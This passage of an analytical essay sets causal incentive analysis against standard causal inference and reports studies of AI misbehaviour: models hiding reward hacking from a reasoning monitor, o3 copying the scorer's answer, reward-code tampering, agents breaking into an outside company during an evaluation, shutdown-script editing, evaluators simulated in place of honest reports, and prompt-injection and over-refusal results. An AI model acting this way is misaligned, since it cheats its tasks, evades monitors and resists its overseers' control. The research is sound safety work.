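The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for such an agent need not contain any information about the transition probabilities. MONA also removes later outcomes from the objective, but a language model trained with it has already learned about the world from text.

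General agents may also lack some of the causal knowledge in incentive diagrams. If two variables change at the same moment, an agent can reach every goal optimally without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know this only if someone may intervene on one of them, for example by tampering with a fuel gauge. Adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals.

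Both theorems concern what an agent's policy encodes. Richens and colleagues say that their result does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, and it covers only environments that the agent fully observes. An observer also can't use the theorems to work out what the agent is trying to do, because they assume that it competently pursues known goals. An agent that ran past the coin would violate that assumption. The theorems support the claim that a capable system could find the paths in a diagram, but a prediction from incentives also requires that the system would follow them.

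Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a model from a capable agent to check the safety of its plans. Such a model might include influences that nobody had noticed, which could help the designer add missing arrows to the diagram. But the procedure takes the list of possible states as given. If the list omits the program that counts clicks, the extracted model will omit it too.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how well an agent's past behaviour predicts what it will do in a new environment. They assume that a world model guides the agent, and they derive bounds on its possible behaviour that no method based on behaviour alone can tighten.

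Suppose an observer knows that the recommender seeks clicks and sees it show only heated posts. The recommender may have learned that heated posts get clicks by agitating people, or that people click on them whatever their mood. The observer's records would be the same either way. But if the site introduced a feature that kept users calm, the recommender would switch to calm posts only if it had learned that the clicks came from agitation.

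### Language models that interfere with their tests

For language models, the evidence that best fits the diagrams comes from training, where the utility node is the reward. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned during reinforcement learning to make coding tests pass without solving the problem, for example by ending the program before the tests could fail. The researchers then penalised the model whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer revealed the plan.

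A diagram would have shown that both results were possible. The model's code affects the testing program as well as the solution, and both affect the reward. Once the penalty is in place, the written reasoning also affects the reward through the monitor, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on what the monitor reads. A designer who drew this path would have known that training might lead the model to hide its cheating rather than stop.

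METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found similar behaviour in finished models. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reports that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could see the whole scoring function, but in under 1 per cent of attempts at a larger set of other tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a faster program. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, and returned that.

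A finished model receives no reward, so the designer would need a reason to make the score the utility here. They would have to argue that training rewarded similar scores and that the habit of pursuing them carried over. With that assumption, the diagram admits an incentive to interfere with the scorer, and an information link from the scoring code to the decision makes the interference easier to plan. The diagram does not predict the rates of cheating, because a perfect optimiser would have cheated whenever cheating gave the higher score, and o3 mostly did not.

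Trained systems depart further from the diagram's predictions when they can change the reward directly. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming, then gave it access to its own reward code. It rewrote the code in far fewer than 1 per cent of trials. The diagram correctly includes a path from action through reward function to reward, which makes tampering possible, but an optimal agent would normally tamper. The low rate fits Turner's prediction better. Exploiting a test does not show that a system values reward for its own sake, since it may have learned that the task is to make tests pass.

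In August 2026, METR reported that agents that attacked an outside company during a security evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A diagram would have shown that the scoring rule has value of information for an agent trying to score well. It would have predicted a break-in only if it had included an arrow from the agents' actions to the outside company's computers, which people who believe a test environment is sealed have no reason to draw.

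### Tests of shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested in 2025 whether language models would allow themselves to be shut down. Each model worked through a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown, and it was able to alter the shutdown script. With no instruction about shutdown, the model o3 prevented it in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow shutdown, o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100 runs.

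If the utility is the number of problems solved, the diagram contains the path

$$\text{edit the script} \to \text{no shutdown} \to \text{problems solved} \to \text{utility},$$

so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the shutdown. This correctly warns of the behaviour that occurred without the instruction. But adding the instruction changes nothing on this path, so the same diagram gives no reason for the drop from 79 to 7. To explain it, one has to let the utility depend on obedience as well.

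Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that the instructions were ambiguous. The prompt contained instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but did not specify which took priority. When they clarified that the shutdown did, the models they tested stopped resisting. They concluded that the models had been trying to follow their instructions and that the results were weak evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

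Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), covers more models and more versions of the prompt. Some models still interfered with shutdown when explicitly told not to, and in some settings the interference rate reached 97 per cent. Clearer instructions generally reduced interference, as did removing language that suggested the model would never run again. Models obeyed the instruction not to interfere less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most authoritative instructions.

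Researchers agree on the diagram's arrows but disagree about what belongs in the utility node. In the original test, a model could edit the script because it aims to finish its task, because it misjudges which instruction has priority, or because it aims to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's prompt separates these explanations better by making the priority clear, since a model that aims to finish the task or survive would still have a reason to resist. Carey and Everitt's condition of obedience requires certainty, so a model that is told to allow shutdown but prevents it in 7 out of 100 runs fails the condition whatever its motive.

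### A diagram in the prompt

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a language model draw a causal influence diagram of its task before it acts, to help it make decisions. The model adds nodes and arrows by calling functions, and a program checks the result for errors such as cycles. Each utility node is labeled as either helpfulness or safety. The diagram is then added to the prompt as text, with an instruction to use it to foresee the results of each action. The model can revise the diagram after every step.

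In one test, a user asks a phone assistant to share the latest text message, which contains a verification code. With an ordinary safety prompt, GPT-4o pointed out that it should not share sensitive information but shared the message anyway. With the diagram, which included a node for violating privacy, it asked the user for consent first.

Hahm and colleagues compared the method with a basic prompt and a safety prompt on 4,050 cases of risky code. The table shows the share of cases each model refused, and then the share in which the harmful code achieved its purpose.

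| Model | Basic prompt | Safety prompt | Causal Influence Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% / 70% | 31% / 54% | 47% / 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% / 73% | 26% / 46% | 48% / 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% / 64% | 42% / 43% | 51% / 37% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11% / 73% | 22% / 60% | 35% / 52% |

GPT-4o refused 80 per cent of 35 risky phone tasks with the method, 54 percentage points more than with the safety prompt. The method also raised the number of attacks resisted, out of ten that hid instructions in messages or posts, from one to seven for GPT-4o and from seven to ten for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

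Achieving these gains roughly tripled the cost of generating each action. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also completed up to 14 per cent fewer harmless phone tasks, mostly because they asked for permission before reading messages. On a third benchmark, of openly harmful requests, the improvement was smaller because the safety prompt alone led to many refusals.

Revising the diagram mattered most when the danger appeared only during the task. In one case, the user told the assistant to follow a friend's suggestion, and the friend's messages described a planned theft. GPT-4o refused 37 per cent of the risky phone tasks without revisions, less than half its refusal rate with them. On the code benchmark, where the danger was visible from the start, revisions made almost no difference.

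It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from causal structure. The main comparisons don't include an agent that put as much extra effort into a plain list of risks, so the diagram may help mainly by prompting the agent to think about consequences. Hahm and colleagues also don't apply the graph tests to the diagrams. The utility nodes record what the model wrote when asked about its objectives, which may not match what training rewarded.

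The model's own weaknesses can also cause errors in the diagram. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 sometimes added incorrect nodes in response to hidden malicious instructions. With the method, Gemini resisted one attack in ten instead of none, while Qwen resisted three in ten with or without it.

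## Whether incentive analysis asks something standard causal inference does not

Incentive analysis uses structural causal models, d-separation and nested counterfactuals, all taken from causal inference. A statistician could reasonably ask whether it covers a distinct subject or whether "incentive" is a new word for quantities that statisticians already define and estimate. The answer depends on what statisticians use these tools to find out.

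### Four questions about causes

Causal inference in machine learning deals mainly with four problems. In *causal discovery*, researchers try to learn which variables affect which. *Identification* concerns whether the available data and the assumed graph determine the size of an effect. *Estimation* means computing that effect from limited data. In *policy learning*, an agent uses causal knowledge to choose actions that score well.

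Suppose a site wants to know whether heated posts get more clicks than calm ones. Half its users are keen and click on 80 per cent of posts of either kind, while the rest click on 20 per cent. An earlier system showed heated posts to 90 per cent of the keen users and 10 per cent of the others. In the logs, people click on heated posts 74 per cent of the time and on calm ones 26 per cent, although the kind of post makes no difference to anyone. The user's keenness $T$ is a *confounder*, a common cause of the post $D$ and the click $U$. If the site recorded it, the effect is identifiable:

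$$P(U = 1 \mid do(D = d)) = \sum_t P(U = 1 \mid D = d, T = t)\, P(T = t),$$

which equals 0.5 for both kinds of post. If the site did not record keenness, no quantity of logs would settle the matter.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) apply these questions to agents in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the environment as a structural causal model that the agent does not fully know, and the agent works from a causal diagram of it. An agent can learn by seeing, by doing or by imagining what would have happened otherwise. For example, a driver might ask what a sensor reading indicates about the road, whether braking hard would avoid an accident, or whether the last near miss would have been an accident without braking.

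The learning tasks in their survey include learning from another agent's records, learning by trial and error, combining the two, and imitating an expert whose reward is unknown. An agent may also have to decide whether to intervene. Suppose a human editor can sense each user's mood, always picks the post that suits it, and always gets a click. A system that cannot see the mood gets a click only half the time if it overrides the editor, so it does best to leave the choice to the editor.

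In all these tasks, success means scoring well on the agent's reward, even in imitation, where the learner has to match the expert on a reward it cannot observe. Bareinboim and colleagues place influence diagrams among the planning methods for known environments. On that view, an influence diagram is useful once causal inference is finished and only the best policy remains to be computed. Incentive analysis also starts from a known environment, but the analyst may not want the best policy.

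| | Standard causal inference | Incentive analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Data, and often a partly known graph | A graph with a decision and a utility, and the assumption that the agent decides optimally |
| Unknown | The arrows, the size of an effect, or the best policy | What every optimal policy responds to or acts through |
| Whose decision | One's own, or that of a learner whose objective one accepts | That of a system whose objective one may want to change |
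| Failure | A wrong estimate, or a policy that scores badly | A policy that scores well by doing something its designer did not want |

The last row shows the difference between the two most clearly. Agitating every user gives the recommender the highest click rate, so as policy learning it is a complete success, and it is a problem for the designer only because she also cares about the users.

### An agent that knows all the causes

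The case for treating incentive analysis as a separate inquiry can be set out in five steps.

1. An agent is good at causal inference if it correctly predicts what its actions would do and picks those that score well on its objective.
2. That objective can differ from what the designer wants, and the agent may be able to influence the process that computes its score.
3. A better causal model changes the agent's predictions but leaves its objective as it was.
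4. So an agent with a perfect causal model still has the incentive to tamper, and can act on it better than an ignorant one.
5. Solving every problem of causal inference for the agent would therefore leave the designer's problem unsolved, and could make it worse.

The first step is a definition, and the gridworld with reversed reward parameters illustrates the second. An example from Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, illustrates the third. A firm advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have happened anyway. If the firm discovers its mistake, it will spend its money differently, but it will still try to make a profit.

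The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for doing its task. It could instead edit one of ten files, one of which contains its score. Editing that file gives a reward of 5, whether or not the agent does the task, and editing any other file gives nothing. An agent that doesn't know which file contains its score would get 0.5 on average by editing one at random, so it does the task. An agent that does know edits the right file and gets 5. This causal knowledge increases the agent's reward by 4, but the designer's task is left undone.

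Both agents have an instrumental control incentive on the scoring file. The ignorant agent's expected reward would be $0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.4$ instead of 1 if it did its task but the files were as they would be if it had edited the third one. The incentive therefore exists with or without the other agent's knowledge, but that knowledge makes tampering the optimal policy.

Bareinboim and colleagues come close to treating trustworthy AI as a problem of causal inference. They argue that present systems are fragile, opaque and hard to trust because they lack an explicit language for the causal mechanisms around them. This may well explain why the systems are fragile, but the agent that edits its score has an accurate model of those mechanisms and still should not be trusted with the files.

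The fifth step is true of causal inference by the agent, but a designer can do causal inference too. She can treat her choice of objective as an intervention and ask how the trained system's behaviour would change. She could test this by training several systems on different objectives and comparing their behaviour. Kenton and colleagues' mechanism nodes represent this kind of dependence of behaviour on the objective.

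Causal reasoning can therefore be used to study incentives. The argument shows only that an agent's own causal inference does not correct them. The incentive definitions let the designer make a prediction before she trains anything, provided she assumes that the system will be optimal. An experiment does not require this assumption, but she has to build the systems first.

### Familiar quantities and a shared theorem

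A statistician might object that causal inference already has these definitions. An instrumental control incentive is a natural indirect effect that is present under all optimal policies. Carey and colleagues trace that effect to work by James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992 and by Pearl in 2001. A response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when no optimal policy is counterfactually fair.

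She is right that computing these quantities for a fixed policy is ordinary causal inference. But she would not normally include the condition "under all optimal policies", which can change the result.

Suppose calm posts settle users and heated posts agitate them, as before, but a calm post now gets a click with probability 0.9 whatever the user's mood. A heated post gets a click with probability 0.9 from an agitated user and 0.4 from a settled one. Always showing heated posts and always showing calm ones are both optimal. An analyst studying a system that shows heated posts would find a large indirect effect through mood, because its click probability would drop from 0.9 to 0.4 if users stayed settled. Yet there is no instrumental control incentive on mood, since a system that shows calm posts does equally well and gains nothing through mood. The analyst's finding is correct for the system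 studied, but the designer learns from the incentive analysis that she can ask for calm posts without losing clicks.

A theorem that both fields proved gives the statistician better evidence. Everitt and colleagues report that two other groups independently discovered their completeness result for value of information after Everitt's group had put an early version online. Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim found it while studying imitation, in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), which first circulated as a technical report in 2020. Sanghack Lee and Bareinboim found it in 2020 while studying where an agent should intervene.

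Lee and Bareinboim's setting shows why a causal-inference researcher would want this theorem. *Contextual Causal Bayesian Optimisation* (2023) restates their notion of a *mixed policy scope*, which pairs each variable to be set with the variables to look at when setting it. A clinic might set a drug's dose after looking at blood pressure, or set a patient's diet after looking at weight, or do both. If the clinic sets only the dose and has ten measurements it could look at, it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ scopes to consider. If the graph shows that six of the measurements are useless whatever functions relate the variables, only $2^4 = 16$ scopes remain, and the clinic can learn a good rule from far fewer patients.

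A designer uses the same theorem to find which inputs an optimal system could do without. The clinic uses the answer to save time, while the designer of a grade predictor learns from it that accuracy gives the system no reason to use gender. The mathematics is the same for both uses because both parties need to know whether an input raises the best attainable utility, which is what value of information measures.

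The shared result covers value of information. Everitt and colleagues present as new the concepts of response incentives and instrumental control incentives, which describe what the system does rather than what would help it. Still, the two fields differ in what people want to know and for whose benefit, not in their methods.

### Economists got there first

Value of information and value of control come from decision analysis. For decades, economists have studied how one party, the *principal*, can pay another, the *agent*, so that the agent does what the principal wants. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), Miller, Milli and Hardt trace the design of decision rules with good incentives to this principal-agent theory, including work by Stephen Ross from 1973.

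This closely resembles reward design. Suppose a shop owner pays her manager a share of each quarter's sales. He can engage in reward gaming by offering steep discounts in the last week of a quarter, which raises that quarter's sales by taking customers from the next. If he also keeps the sales ledger, he can record sales that never happened, which makes him like an agent that can edit its own reward program.

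Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result, as in an auction. Everitt and colleagues accept that its aim is closely related to theirs, since both involve shaping the behaviour of rational agents by choosing objectives and environments. In practice, they write, the work differs because the main difficulty in mechanism design is that people have private information and preferences. An agent's designer, by contrast, chooses its objective, and her difficulty is the causal structure of its environment, which is of little interest in most of mechanism design.

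This contrast fits a grade predictor better than it fits a large language model. A language model's developers choose its training reward, but they can't be sure what objective it has learned (private preferences), and it may have information they lack (private information). Private information also matters in the partially observable off-switch game.

AI researchers were not the first to ask what an optimiser will do with an objective. The economists who developed principal-agent theory asked it earlier, but they were designing contracts rather than estimating effects, so this history does not support the view that the question belongs to causal inference.

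### People who adapt to a classifier

One field, however, combines the two. Harris (2024), in *Causal inference under incentives*, lists studies of what happens when the people in an experiment care which treatment they get. For instance, some participants in a drug trial will not take the drug that the researchers assigned. Incentives mostly make effects harder to estimate in these studies, but in one they also provide evidence. When a decision-maker changes its rule for assessing people, they change their behaviour in response, and the rule can serve as an *instrument*, a variable that affects a treatment and is related to the outcome only through that treatment.

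Another study on the list, by Wang and colleagues (2023), already addresses a problem of objective design. A hospital rated on the average outcome of the patients it treats has a reason to select healthier patients. Suppose one patient would recover with probability 0.95 if treated and 0.90 if not, and another with probability 0.60 if treated and 0.20 if not. Treating only the healthier patient gives the hospital an average of 0.95, while treating both gives 0.775. Wang and colleagues propose rewarding the total effect of treatment instead, which is 0.05 for the healthier patient alone and 0.45 for both. According to Harris, they prove that this measure maximises the patients' total welfare. To use it, the hospital's assessors have to estimate a causal effect.

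Miller and colleagues study *strategic classification*, where people change their features to get a better decision. In their example, a software company screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. The company has encouraged improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but gaming if good engineers merely tend to contribute.

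To define this, they assume that a person with features $x$ who faces a classifier $f$ picks the change $a$ that maximises $f(x + a) - c(a; x)$, where $c$ is the cost of the change. Let $\Delta(X, f)$ be the features after this adaptation and $Y$ the quality that the company cares about. The improvement that $f$ produces is

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_{X := \Delta(X, f)} - Y\,\right].$$

The classifier encourages improvement if this is positive and gaming otherwise.

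Knowing whether a classifier uses causes of $Y$ is not enough to predict how people will respond to it. Suppose practice raises skill, skill raises a test score, and the company looks only at the score. Candidates can practise more, by an amount $a_X$, or raise the score directly by memorising old tests, by an amount $a_Z$. If the total effort is $\tfrac{1}{2}a_X^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}a_X a_Z + \tfrac{5}{8}a_Z^2$, each activity makes the other easier. The best response is then $a_X = 0.5$ and $a_Z = 1$, and average skill rises by 0.5. If the middle term has a plus sign, the two activities compete for the candidate's time. The best response is then $a_X = -0.5$ and $a_Z = 1$, and average skill falls by 0.5, even though the causal graph and the classifier are the same.

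Their main theorem shows that anyone who can reliably design classifiers that encourage improvement can also do causal discovery. Suppose one knows which variables are directly connected but not which way the arrows point. Take two connected variables, $V$ and $W$. Treat $W$ as the quality to improve, and set the costs so that people will change only $V$. If $V$ causes $W$, some classifier can get people to raise $W$. If $W$ causes $V$, no such classifier exists, because changing $V$ does not affect $W$. A procedure that always finds a classifier when one exists, and otherwise reports failure, therefore gives the direction of the arrow. Repeating this for every connected pair gives the direction of every arrow in the graph, which observational data alone cannot do in general.

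The proof assumes that some change to a cause always raises its effect on average. Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for the design of cost functions. They add that neither result makes incentive design impossible. They conclude that attempts to encourage improvement without causal reasoning are unlikely to work.

This objection does the most to weaken the distinction between incentive analysis and standard causal inference, and the paper's title states it bluntly. The theorem shows that solving the incentive problem also solves a causal one, but the converse does not follow. A company that knew every arrow in the diagram would still have to work out how candidates respond to each rule, and the two cost functions above show that those responses can reverse the result.

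The two fields also differ in whose incentives they cover. Miller and colleagues note that they study the incentives a classifier creates for individuals, while Everitt and colleagues' 2019 work covers those of the decision-maker. One can get around this difference by treating a trained system as the applicant and its reward function as the classifier. Gaming in Miller and colleagues' sense then becomes reward gaming. But reward function tampering has no counterpart, because their applicants can change only their own features, not the rule that scores them.

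Later work in the field has moved further towards causal models. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops the usual assumption that true outcomes stay the same when people modify their features, so its learning algorithm has to predict both how people will respond and how their response will affect the outcome. A recommender's designer would face two similar problems in predicting how users would change under a new system.

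### What the remedies have to estimate

The remedies for bad incentives also look like standard causal inference, whatever incentive analysis contributes to the diagnosis. A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks needs a predictor that leaves out the effect of changed opinions. A path-specific objective needs counterfactual quantities that experiments may be unable to identify.

All of this is true and limits what incentive analysis can do by itself. But the recommender's designer wants to know how often settled users would click on heated posts only because of the incentive, which a site that cared only about clicks would not need to know.

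Estimation errors also matter more when an optimiser uses the estimates than when a researcher does. Suppose a hundred posts all have a true click rate of 0.5, and the estimates are right on average but too high for some posts and too low for others. The average is fine for a report on the site's performance, but a system that shows the post with the highest estimate picks one whose rate is overestimated, which is the winner's curse again.

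### Confounding in preference data

Some work on alignment is standard causal inference from start to finish. Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. They fit it to records of people's choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a problem of estimating effects. The prompt $x$ and the two responses $y$ and $y'$ are the treatment, and the person's choice is the outcome. The usual model of that choice is

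$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The data can reveal only the difference between the two rewards, because adding the same amount to both leaves every choice unchanged.

Predicting choices between responses that nobody has yet compared requires textbook assumptions from causal inference. There must be no hidden common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and every relevant combination of features must have some chance of appearing in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that common ways of collecting preferences violate both assumptions. If people write their own prompts, medical experts will ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and prefer them. A reward model may then predict that everyone who asks such a question wants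 jargon.

To measure the damage from missing combinations, they trained reward models on responses whose truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees. The preferred response was the one with the higher weighted score, with one quarter of the weight on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following. They tested each model on new examples with the same correlation as its training data and on examples with a negative correlation.

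| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A test on data like the training data would reveal little of the problem, since the middle column barely changes. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset from which the examples came. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that identification has not failed, because a model with unlimited data could still separate the two features. However, the informative examples are rare.

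Their other experiment concerns confounding. Some people judged responses by how helpful they were and others by how harmless, and each group mostly wrote prompts that suited its purpose. When a person's purpose completely determined the kind of prompt, all three model designs were just below 55 per cent accurate on the opposite combination, such as a helpfulness judgement on a prompt designed to elicit harm. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy improved as the link between purpose and prompt weakened, and a design that discouraged the model from encoding the kind of prompt helped most. All the models received each person's purpose as an input, which real developers seldom have. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that developers change how they collect data, by deliberately intervening on the features of responses.

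*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes preference learning in much the same way, but treats the prompt as the confounder and only the pair of responses as the treatment. It also cites a proposal to remove confounding with instrumental variables. A related problem occurs when a system learns from an expert who can see things it cannot. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) combine recent imitation methods with causal adjustment for this hidden information. In their tests, every method that ignored the causal structure failed to learn meaningful behaviour, while theirs sometimes outperformed the expert.

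Researchers can do all this without mentioning incentives, and a developer who neglects it may train a model on the wrong reward. But even if the reward model predicted exactly how any person would judge any response, a language model trained on those predictions would still be rewarded for false answers that people find convincing. Its diagram would still contain the path response → person's belief → judgement → reward, so it would admit an instrumental control incentive on what the person believes.

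### Eliciting what a system knows

A recent theorem about honesty is a harder test of the distinction. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study how developers could train a system to report what it believes, including about things they cannot check. Paul Christiano and colleagues posed this problem in 2021. A variable is *latent* if the developers do not observe it, and the training reward cannot depend directly on such a variable.

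An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it reports what the system itself considers most probable. In symbols, let $\mathcal{M}^A$ be the system's own model of the world. The answer $D = y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if, for every alternative $\hat y$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \geq \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D).$$

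Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a system that is capable and informed enough is honest exactly when it is truthful. Developers might hope to use this result by rewarding correct answers.

The difficulty appears in one of their examples, where a system learns to say whether pieces of code are correct and a human engineer marks its answers. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, a system that reports whether the code is correct gets full marks, and so does a system that reports what the engineer would think. Friedl and colleagues call the second system an *evaluation simulator*. Suppose each system later examines code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest system reports the flaw, but the simulator calls the code correct, even if it has found the flaw.

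Their impossibility theorem generalises this. Suppose the reward depends on an evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in all the training situations, it may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent.

This has the form of an identification problem, because two hypotheses about the agent's goal fit the same observations equally well, just as two graphs can fit the same data. No incentive favours the simulator, because honesty is also optimal in training. The platform game with the coin had the same ambiguity. A perfect causal model would not resolve the ambiguity either, and Friedl and colleagues point out that Richens and Everitt's theorem about such models assumes a fixed goal for the agent.

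Another of their theorems covers an evaluator whose mistakes during training an agent can learn to predict. In that case, *every* robustly capable agent is the simulator, which gives the engineer's wrong answers because it is rewarded for them. Like the definition of a response incentive, this is a claim about all optimal policies, and it belongs to incentive analysis.

Together, the theorems describe a difficulty that ordinary identification problems lack. To tell two causal graphs apart, a researcher runs an experiment for which the graphs predict different results. Here, the two kinds of agent differ only where the evaluator errs. If the developers add such cases to training and have the same evaluator mark them, they remove the ambiguity by rewarding the simulator. They could instead plant flaws that the evaluator doesn't know about, but that tests the agent only on flaws that people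 can plant.

The impossibility theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, not that it is likely to, and real training methods may favour some capable agents over others. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent share the same set of variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. The theorem covers only methods that depend on the agent's behaviour, and they suggest using interpretability tools to reward a system for reporting what its internal computations represent. That would supply the missing data, which is the usual remedy for an identification problem. But once the reward depends on what the tools detect, the diagram has a path from the system's internal computations to its reward, and the developers have to ask whether training will make the system honest or only make it appear honest when measured with the tools.
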